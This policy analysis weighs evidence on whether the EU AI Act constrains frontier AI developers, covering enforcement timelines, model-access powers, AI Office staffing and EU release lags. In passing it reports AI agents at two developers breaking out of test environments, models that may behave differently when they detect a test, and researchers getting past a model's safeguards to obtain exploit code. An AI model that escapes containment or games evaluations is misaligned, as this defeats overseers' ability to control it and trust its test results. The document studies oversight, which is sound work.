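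That fine covered the design of X's blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The Commission left the harder questions, about illegal content and the manipulation of information, for later. It might likewise first punish an AI developer for a missing document or a poor answer, which is easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

Cases that end in commitments can be much faster. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in points for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme as an interim measure. TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok also promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case. But TikTok had launched the programme only in France and Spain, and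 could give it up without changing its main product. Another TikTok case, over its advertising archive, also ended in commitments but took from 19 February 2024 to 5 December 2025.

The table applies these intervals to an AI Act case that opens on 15 January 2027. If the case opened in mid-December, each date would be about a month earlier.

| Step in a Digital Services Act case | Days after opening | Same interval from 15 January 2027 |
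|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, binding commitments | 105 | 30 April 2027 |
| X, preliminary findings | 207 | 10 August 2027 |
| TikTok advertising, binding commitments | 655 | 31 October 2028 |
| X, fine | 718 | 2 January 2029 |

An AI Act case could move faster because both companies have admitted the basic facts, but other differences suggest it would be slower. The Commission has never decided what an adequate assessment of the risk of escape looks like, and it would also have to win the argument about testing. The enforcing unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and two parallel cases would take up much of its time. The procedural rules would permit a fine within a few months of opening a case, so the main constraints are evidence, staff and legal caution.

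A court ruling on scope would take longer still. Zalando, the German online retailer, sued in June 2023, arguing that the strictest part of the Digital Services Act did not apply to it. The EU's General Court rejected its claim 26 months later, in September 2025. If OpenAI challenged a decision in mid-2027, a judgment at that pace would come in the second half of 2029, and an appeal to the Court of Justice could add another year or more. A judge could suspend the decision much sooner, but that would normally leave the question of scope open.

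By the end of 2027, the Commission will probably have opened at least one of the two cases and may well have issued preliminary findings. Binding commitments are possible by then, but a fine is unlikely and a final ruling on the research exemption is very unlikely.

### What each outcome would show

The next table gives probabilities for the most important public result against either company by the end of 2027. As before, these are guesses, and the last column is for a reader who started at 50%. "New commitments" means binding promises to do something costly that the company was not already doing. Promises to continue existing practice count as a closed case.

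| Most important result by the end of 2027 | If the rules bind | If they do not | New estimate that they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case opened | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Case open, no outcome | 45% | 42% | 52% |
| Case closed without a fine or new commitments | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| New commitments | 25% | 6% | 81% |
| Fine | 5% | 2% | 71% |

A case that is still open is the most likely result, and it would hardly change the estimate. It would show that the Commission is willing to open a case, but the Commission could open one against a developer that has already changed its testing or against one that has ignored every warning. Preliminary findings would reveal more if the Commission published a summary, because they would have to identify the practices it considers inadequate. Other developers could then compare their own tests with those findings.

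If the Commission opens no proceedings within a year of Bloomberg's report, it might have accepted the companies' answers, doubted that it could win on scope, or given in to political pressure. Only the first explanation is compatible with rules that bind strongly, and even then the companies might have made their changes for other reasons. The absence of a case would matter much less if there were evidence of a private settlement, for example if both companies started to let outside experts inspect their test environments shortly after discussions with the AI Office.

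The Commission's reasons for closing a case would matter more than the closure itself. If it closed the OpenAI case because testing falls outside the Act, every developer would learn that the EU can't penalise what happens before release. If it closed the case because OpenAI had rebuilt its test environment and submitted a better risk assessment, the proceedings may have worked. Outsiders may not learn the reason, because the regulation requires the Commission to adopt a decision but not to publish it.

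The value of a commitment depends on what the company was already doing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems. If OpenAI had already cut off internet access during hacking tests, a promise to continue would change little, although it might stop the company from relaxing the rule later. A promise to let independent experts check that each test environment is isolated before every major test would change more, especially if it delayed tests or releases.

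Pandit also notes that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. A commitment that names one model may therefore become irrelevant within months, while one that covers the developer's testing methods would also apply to later models. The Commission would need to understand those methods well to write such a commitment, which is another reason for the detailed questions in October and November.

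American pressure makes commitments harder to interpret. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both companies demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. OpenAI also faces the California lawsuit. A company facing all of these could tighten its testing once and offer the same measures to every authority. Commitments would be stronger evidence that the EU rules bind if they covered something the American authorities had not asked about, such as risks specific to Europe.

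**A fine** scores below new commitments in the table because it penalises past conduct and doesn't by itself require anything new. A €120 million fine, the same as X's, would be 0.6% of turnover for a developer that earns €20 billion a year, and the company might treat it as a cost of doing business. How far the fine's influence spread would depend partly on the reason for it. A fine for a misleading answer would lead developers to check their letters more carefully, while one for an inadequate risk assessment would give every frontier developer a reason to reconsider how it contains its models.

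**A court ruling on scope** is not in the table because it is so unlikely by the end of 2027, but it could matter more than any fine. If the courts adopted Scannell's reading, the Act could still bind developers when they release models in the EU, but not during the months of internal testing in which both companies' agents broke out. Developers would also have a reason to run their riskiest experiments before release. If the courts adopted the lifecycle reading, a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe would have to manage the model's risks from the start of pre-training. Either ruling would establish what the law requires, but it would not show whether developers comply.

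## Official access to models and the case of Claude Mythos

The Commission has had to judge OpenAI and Anthropic mainly by what the companies told it. To check their answers independently, officials would have to test the models themselves. In spring 2026, the EU tried to get access to an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, before it had the legal power to demand access. The outcome can be compared with any access the EU has obtained since gaining that power in August.

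### The Mythos talks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that most of these organisations were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports, but no EU body did.

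The Commission began by meeting with Anthropic. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said on 4 May that the company had briefed officials on Mythos's cyber capabilities and risks. That week Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. She also said that the Office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos. Without the model, the Office must have based that analysis on Anthropic's briefings and published material.

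OpenAI then offered the Commission its newest cybersecurity model, which Schaefer calls ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in a letter. On 11 May Regnier told reporters that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, but that talks with Anthropic were "not at a stage where we can speculate on potential access", as quoted in Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times by then.

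Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had already provided the access it offered. Schaefer wrote on 12 May that OpenAI was already sharing the model with the AI Office, businesses and governments, and that its engineers would give security briefings. LaCasse describes talks about access. It is unclear whether the AI Office ever tested the model. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to make the offer, which made it look cooperative while officials were complaining about its main rival.

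Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic told the Commission that weekend that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body with access.

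The two sides still had to agree on terms. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source who said the priority was a framework for "secure access" on the European side. According to heise online, the talks also covered how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. A US order that temporarily withdrew Anthropic's newest models then added to the delay.

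According to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a later version. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA was testing the model but could use it only for defence, and that the agency did not have the newest version, 5.1.

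The agreement gave the EU a useful tool but did not amount to supervision of Anthropic. ENISA helps European organisations defend their networks and has no role in enforcing the AI Act against model developers. It can look for vulnerabilities in European software without assessing whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate, which is the AI Office's job. The Commission's confirmation mentioned only ENISA, so the AI Office may still have had no access of its own.

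### Whether Mythos was on the EU market

If Anthropic had not placed Mythos on the EU market, it could argue that the AI Act's duties did not apply to the model. In that case, even the powers that took effect in August might not have helped the Commission.

Mythos Preview was probably not on the EU market in spring 2026. Anthropic offered it by invitation only, mainly to American organisations, and Sioli spoke of what the company should do "if and when" it released the model to the public.

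A model can be on the EU market without a public launch, because supplying it commercially for use there is enough. Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase all have employees in the EU. If any of these companies used Mythos there, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had supplied it for that use.

In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considers another route, the Act's coverage of some cases in which people in the EU use the output of an AI system located elsewhere. CMS finds it unclear whether this would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack software there. It adds that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for testing before release. But Glasswing's members were using Mythos to repair software they depended on, which weakens that defence because it looks more like ordinary use than research.

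The Commission asked about the model's systemic risks anyway, according to a Courthouse News report that Tech Jacks Solutions summarises. It was allowed to ask, but it could not yet fine Anthropic for refusing to answer.

Anthropic's position weakened in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. If the two share a large pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as one model, so selling Fable 5 in the EU would bring both under the Act. The AI Office could then ask for the less restricted version, which is more useful for studying dangerous abilities. The Commission has not publicly made this argument, and Cornelißen notes that in September it declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

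Developers don't need official approval before launching a model, even one the Act clearly covers. The Act requires an assessment before some high-risk AI systems go on sale, but not for systemic-risk models, as Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic’s Mythos* points out. Virkkunen has said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market, but the Act gives that task to the developer. In September the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

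### What the Commission can now demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act if a developer's answers to an information request are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.

The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic that the Commission was assessing in December therefore affect its access to their models as well as any fines. If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it can test the companies' models for compliance. Otherwise, it would have to justify an evaluation by pointing to a systemic risk.

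The detailed rules are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also governs fines. Its Article 2 requires the Commission to adopt a decision specifying the kind of access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. This matters because some tests involve thousands of long runs, which a developer could frustrate with a slow connection.

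The European Commission lists several kinds of access in the regulation. The right-hand column below gives examples of what an evaluator could check with each.

| Access | Example of what an evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Whether the model helps with a cyberattack, and how easily users can get around its safeguards |
| Model weights | What the model could do if a thief retrained it to remove its safeguards |
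| Source code | How the developer's filters and monitoring work |
| Hosting infrastructure | Who can reach the weights, and how well the developer protects them |
| The system's internal state during use | Whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test |

The Commission can also ask for "internal access", and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. An evaluator could therefore work with a version of the model that lacks the public product's safeguards. The Commission has no power to inspect offices, but access to infrastructure would partly make up for this by letting evaluators check some of what a developer has written about its security.

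The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over its weights if an API would be enough. It could also object that Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means" but not weights, though this argument looks weak because the wording is open-ended and the article requires the Commission to set out the details. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

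Developers normally log how people use their models. The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluators, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions and train the model to pass them. But the logs also help a developer notice if someone steals the model through an evaluator's account, so a developer could reasonably ask for other security measures in return.

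Articles 3 and 4 let the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, use a public procurement procedure, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

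The check on contracts could complicate appointments, because organisations that know how to test frontier models often learned by working for the companies that build them. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A developer can object to an appointment, but the objection can end it only by "manifestly and unequivocally" proving that the expert fails the criteria.

By early December the Commission had confirmed several information requests but had not announced any use of Article 92.

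### Whether the AI Office has the staff

Published staff numbers for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, but they don't all cover the same staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament, in a reply reported by Pisonero Hernández, that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The larger figure covers the whole Office, whose work also includes promoting AI in European industry.

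The figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and describes the evaluation unit in late July. This is probably the unit that Virkkunen called the AI safety unit. The difference between 36 and "over 40" could be due to staff turnover or to whether the count includes temporary staff and unfilled posts. Either way, about 40 people have to read developers' reports, follow up incidents, assess answers to information requests and test models.

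Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030, which Christoph cites, covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. It would roughly quadruple the team of 36 or 40 people who do that work. Comparing it with the 140 staff of the whole AI Office would greatly understate the shortage. In April, people inside the Office said it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites.

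Outside contractors can do part of the work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In July 2026, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced another call to expand the Commission's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of being operational by 2027.

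She also promised a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing how critical sectors such as energy and finance can safely use AI to defend themselves. The platform could give officials useful experience, but it would not by itself give the AI Office a way to check whether developers comply.

The AI Office also has a post for a Lead Scientific Adviser, who is meant to ensure the scientific quality of its model evaluations. The Commission was still trying to fill the post in mid-2025. A respected scientist in that role would help the Office if a developer challenged its methods, since no court has yet decided what counts as a sound evaluation of a frontier model.

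Expertise may be a bigger constraint than headcount. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing needed highly qualified specialists, experience and time. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer in May that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", whereas the British institute had a proven record. He suggested that Anthropic might be giving access only to the best outside testers to reduce the risk of leaks. The AI Office can't easily build a record without access to models, which is one reason to give it the power to compel that access.

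A rough calculation suggests that the AI Office could still carry out a few evaluations. If ten of its 40 safety staff are free for hands-on testing and an evaluation takes five people three months, the Office could run two evaluations at a time, or eight a year. If half of those ten had to work on the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it could still manage four. These figures are guesses, and a difficult model might take twice as long. Even so, the staff shortage explains why the Office cannot test every important release, but it would be a weaker explanation if the Office had done no evaluations at all by the end of 2027.

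The Office can also practise on models whose weights are public, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, because it can download them without permission. It needs Article 92 mainly for models that developers keep on their own servers.

### Checking what developers declare

In their November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, policy organisations and researchers called for independent checks on what developers declare. According to Uuk, the letter's two examples were how much compute developers used and how their models performed in tests.

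A developer that underestimates its training compute can wrongly place its model below the threshold for the systemic-risk class, and so outside the duties in Article 55. To check the figure, officials would need records from the data centres or details of the training run, which they cannot get by questioning the finished model. Test results are easier to verify. If a developer reports that its model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks, an evaluator with API access can repeat the test. But the evaluator also needs to know which tools the developer used and how many attempts it allowed, because better tools or more attempts might have raised the score to 50%.

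The think tank CEPS had made a similar argument in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (June 2026). It wanted the AI Office to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' claims, and complained that ENISA had spent weeks asking a private company for access. The Hungarian government has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

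In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) considers access necessary but not sufficient. Developers also decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. An evaluator could confirm every number in a developer's report and still miss that testing stopped too early. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

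The Commission says publicly that it already has the powers it needs and will use them if necessary. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". In October Virkkunen said the Commission stood ready "to take all necessary steps", as Bot Mutiny reports. She partly concedes the letter's argument by planning to expand evaluation capacity, since the Commission would have little need for more evaluators if it could rely on what developers write. The remaining disagreement is mostly about urgency, as the letter's signatories want the Commission to move from questions to evaluations now.

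### What the first evaluation would show

Voluntary access is weak evidence that the EU rules bind, because the developer decides what to share and on what terms. Anthropic gave access to an EU agency that doesn't supervise it, limited the use to defence and held back the newest version, 5.1. Techzine cites an insider who says the British institute did not receive 5.1 either. About a month after the Commission gained the power to demand access, the EU therefore had no newer version of Mythos than Britain, which had no such power.

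When the Commission compels an evaluation, it chooses the model and the kind of access, and the developer may have to show officials something it would rather keep private. The Commission can't order a developer to reduce a systemic risk without an evaluation, so carrying one out also makes a later demand for better safeguards credible.

The power to compel access may still lead developers to give some of it voluntarily. In May Regnier said that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began, and Anthropic made its offer to ENISA within weeks. Pressure from politicians and OpenAI's example could explain the offer equally well. Stronger evidence of the power's effect would be a developer giving the AI Office access to weights, or to a model without safeguards, after refusing the same access to Britain's institute.

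The table gives illustrative probabilities for what the public will know by the end of 2027, again for a reader who started at 50%. "Deep access" means access well beyond a normal customer's, such as access to the weights or to an unrestricted version of the model.

| Known by the end of 2027 | If the rules bind | If they do not | New estimate that they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access decision, developer complies | 25% | 8% | 76% |
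| Access decision, developer refuses or obstructs | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| No decision, but deep access by agreement | 30% | 16% | 65% |
| None of these | 41% | 70% | 37% |

A first decision ordering access to a model would show that the Commission is willing to test a developer's claims. How much it showed about the developer would depend on what the Commission ordered. A week of API access to a model already on sale would demand almost nothing of the company. An order for the weights of a model like Mythos would be a severe test for both sides, because the developer would have to hand them over and the Commission would have to prove that it could keep them secure. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer then changed a safeguard because of what the evaluators found.

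If a developer refused the Commission access to a model, confidence in the rules would fall at first, but the Commission's response would matter more. If it fined the developer and then got access, that would be strong evidence that its power to demand access works. If it quietly accepted a weaker offer, other developers would learn that they can bargain over a legal duty. The reason for the refusal would also matter. The US government opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring, and the order in June barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. A developer subject to both a similar order and an Article 92 decision might have to break one law to obey the other. Its refusal would then show the limits of the EU's power over American companies, but little about whether the developer takes the AI Act seriously.

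**No known use** of the access power is the most likely outcome, and it would be fairly weak evidence against the rules. The regulation does not require the Commission to announce an access decision, so an evaluation could happen without public knowledge. New evaluators may also not arrive until sometime in 2027. The evidence would be stronger if officials still relied on a company's own account of its model after the Commission had publicly rejected the company's answers as inadequate, or after another agent had escaped from a test.

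## Release dates and safeguards for users in the EU

The Commission can test a model without telling the public, but release dates are public. If the AI Act made frontier models much more expensive to sell in Europe, Europeans might get them later than Americans, or in a more restricted form. Since mid-2025, the main frontier models have generally been released in both markets on the same day. Some products built on those models have reached Europe late, but other laws seem to explain most of those delays.

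### Earlier delays and the laws behind them

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the US on 27 September 2023 and in the EU on 20 March 2025, 540 days later. The main obstacle was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta, asked the company to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta put the European launch on hold. The EU version handled only text at launch, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data.

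Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, when it delayed Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the EU. iPhone users in the US got the features on 28 October 2024, and those in the EU got them 154 days later, on 31 March 2025. Mac users in the EU could use them from October. The Commission had applied the DMA's strictest duties to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's. Apple's explanation is unusually credible because only the version under those duties was late.

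Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, are a less clear case. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as quoted in Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*. Press reports at the time attributed the complaint to data protection law. The licences for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 denied the multimodal models to people and companies based in the EU, but still let Europeans use finished products that other companies had built on them. That exception would make little sense if Meta had wanted to protect Europeans from a dangerous model.

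The most systematic count of such cases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% of them came out later than in the US or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets to regulation, mainly data protection law. Another nine had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

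GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the AI Act among the laws that companies most often cite for delays, but gives no example of a model that the Act held back.

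The study also shows that an app can reach Europe late even when the model behind it does not. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, but European programmers could use the model through Anthropic's API on the day it launched in the US.

### Model releases since mid-2025

The table compares when notable releases by the five best-known developers became generally available in the US and the EU. A lag of zero means that the company announced no later date for the EU. Some launches take several days to reach every account, both in Europe and elsewhere.

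| Model | General release in the US | EU lag in days | What else affected access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 0 | |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | 0 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 0 | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 0 | |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 0 | Withdrawn everywhere from 12 June to 1 July |
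| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | 0 | Limited preview first, at the US government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8 September 2026 | 0 | Selected organisations first, from 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 | 0 | |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | 26 October 2026 | 0 | |

Meta unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Its EU delay is listed as zero because GovAI found that no publicly released model came late to the EU in the first five months of 2026. GovAI also found that delays had generally become rarer over time. It suggests this was because companies had built up their compliance departments and had more to gain from launching everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

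OpenAI staged the launch of GPT-6 Astra by type of customer, not by region. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying subscribers were to follow within days. Amazon's cloud customers got it on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI's Lithuanian launch page lists the same terms, with no exception for Europe.

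OpenAI had its own reasons for staging the release. Notebookcheck reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy, and that a spokesperson also mentioned limited computing capacity. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Astra too, according to Cornelißen.

There is therefore no visible change after 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, but the test is weak. The later rows all come from OpenAI, whose release notes state which regions a launch leaves out, so they don't show whether Google or xAI changed its practice. The sample is also small. OpenAI released five models in September and October, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The long-run rate of European delays in GovAI's data is 11%. If each of the five models had independently had that chance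 of a delay, the chance of seeing none would still have been 0.89^5, or 56%.

### Products that reached Europe late

Some product features, however, were withheld from EU users or reached them later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list three explicit exclusions between late June and the end of October 2026, each covering the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK. Meta's agent, also called Muse, carries out tasks such as booking trips and managing email. It came to the EU three months after its American launch.

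| Product | US launch | EU launch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public publishing in ChatGPT Sites, a website builder | 9 July 2026 | None recorded by 30 October | At least 113 days |
| Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to a user's recent activity on a Mac | 13 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 7 days |
| Dots, always-on agents, for individual Pro subscribers | 29 September 2026 | None recorded by 30 October | At least 31 days |
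| Muse | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 90 days |

OpenAI's notes give no reason for the three exclusions, but the list of countries suggests that the AI Act was not the company's main concern. The list includes Switzerland and the UK, which do not apply the Act but have data protection laws similar to the EU's.

The Act's model duties also don't explain well why the notes exclude individual European subscribers from using the dots. The dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling in Europe, and the notes don't mention a similar exclusion for business customers. Chapter V doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The Act could still matter indirectly, because a developer has to keep assessing a model's systemic risks after release, and an agent that works unsupervised for days might add to them. But that risk would remain when the customer is a business.

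These exclusions did not become more frequent after enforcement began on 2 August. The notes show one in the 38 days before that date and two in the 90 days after. OpenAI's notes for business customers show an earlier exclusion, from about the end of May, of a feature that lets the model operate Windows computers. Many other features, such as ChatGPT's tools for personal finance and health records, launched only in the US, so users in many places outside Europe also had to wait.

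Muse has the longest completed lag of 2026 in the table, at 90 days. StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) gives 8 September as the date of the American launch, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch on 7 December. But the UK got Muse only in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). The UK therefore also waited for at least 54 of the 90 days, and the AI Act is unlikely to explain that part of the delay.

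Privacy is a more plausible cause. Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation that found Muse agents had read users' encrypted messages in apps such as Signal without explicit permission. GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes two settings for personal data, one for what the agent may read and one for whether Meta may use conversations to improve its models. The Digital Markets Act is a weaker explanation than it was for Apple because, according to iTouch.hu, Muse does not currently count as a core platform service under that law.

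The launch also shows that the AI Act's burdens on Meta, including the threat of fines, did not outweigh the value of the European market. Meta released a powerful agent there four months after the Commission gained the power to fine it, without having signed the Code of Practice.

### The American order of June 2026

The US government caused the largest interruption to European access in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

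On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The company still complied, and because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it cut off Americans as well.

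Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company restored access to the models. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before, which was a drawback for customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

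OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met a similar obstacle. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Proton, the company showed the US government its plans before the launch and, "at their request", first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) attributes the delay to American concerns about cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the model worldwide on 9 July with US government approval (*OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work Worldwide*).

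A count of days without access would include both episodes, although EU law caused neither. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. In September, Cornelißen advised German software teams to plan for losing a model. The article was about the Commission's power to recall models, but it used the American order as its example.

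The June order had a date, an official cause and a measurable effect on a product, and Anthropic obeyed it while openly disagreeing. By December, no EU action under Chapter V had produced a comparable public result. But the two systems differ, and because the AI Act doesn't require approval before release, even a strict EU regime would more often lead to longer testing or better security than to a sudden withdrawal.

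### Why a simultaneous launch reveals little

The same episode shows how a rule in one place can change a product everywhere. The American government was worried about foreigners, but the new classifier screened everyone's requests. A comparison of the American and European versions of Fable 5 in July would have found no difference, so it could have missed the government's influence on the safeguards.

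EU rules could also affect users outside the EU, since companies prefer one procedure for all countries. Regional versions are also hard to keep separate, because users can disguise their location and a company that buys access to a model may serve customers on several continents. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European standards the "Brussels effect".

The AI Act could also make a developer test for a few extra weeks before launching everywhere, which would delay the release without creating a European lag. To detect that delay, an outsider would need to know when the developer finished training the model and what it did between then and the release. Even then, the extra weeks could be due to American law or the company's own policy.

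Developers also have a strong commercial reason to launch in Europe at once. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* describes EU countries as among the company's top markets for subscribers. Such a company would probably pay considerable compliance costs rather than lose a month of European sales to a rival.

None of the five developers appears to have introduced a safeguard against systemic risk only for EU users. OpenAI describes Astra's protections, such as automated checks that block harmful responses, without distinguishing between regions. Anthropic says it tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, and names no EU body. The clearest differences in Europe are the Llama licences and the missing product features, neither of which makes a model safer.

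None of the five appears to have publicly attributed a particular model's launch date to the AI Act either. Joel Kaplan of Meta came closest in July 2025, when he predicted that the Code would hold back frontier AI in Europe, but he was arguing against signing the Code, not explaining a delay. Companies may avoid such statements for legal reasons, because a developer that says it needed two more months to comply has admitted that its model was not ready to meet the law.

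### What a delay could mean

A delay caused by the AI Act would show that the rules bind, but not that they make models safer. The best way to judge whether a delay improved safety is to check what changed in the product before it arrived. Meta AI came to Europe with fewer functions and a different approach to European data, so the product did change. OpenAI released Computer History to Europeans a week late, and the feature was off by default both before and after that release. Nothing in OpenAI's notes suggests that it became safer during that week.

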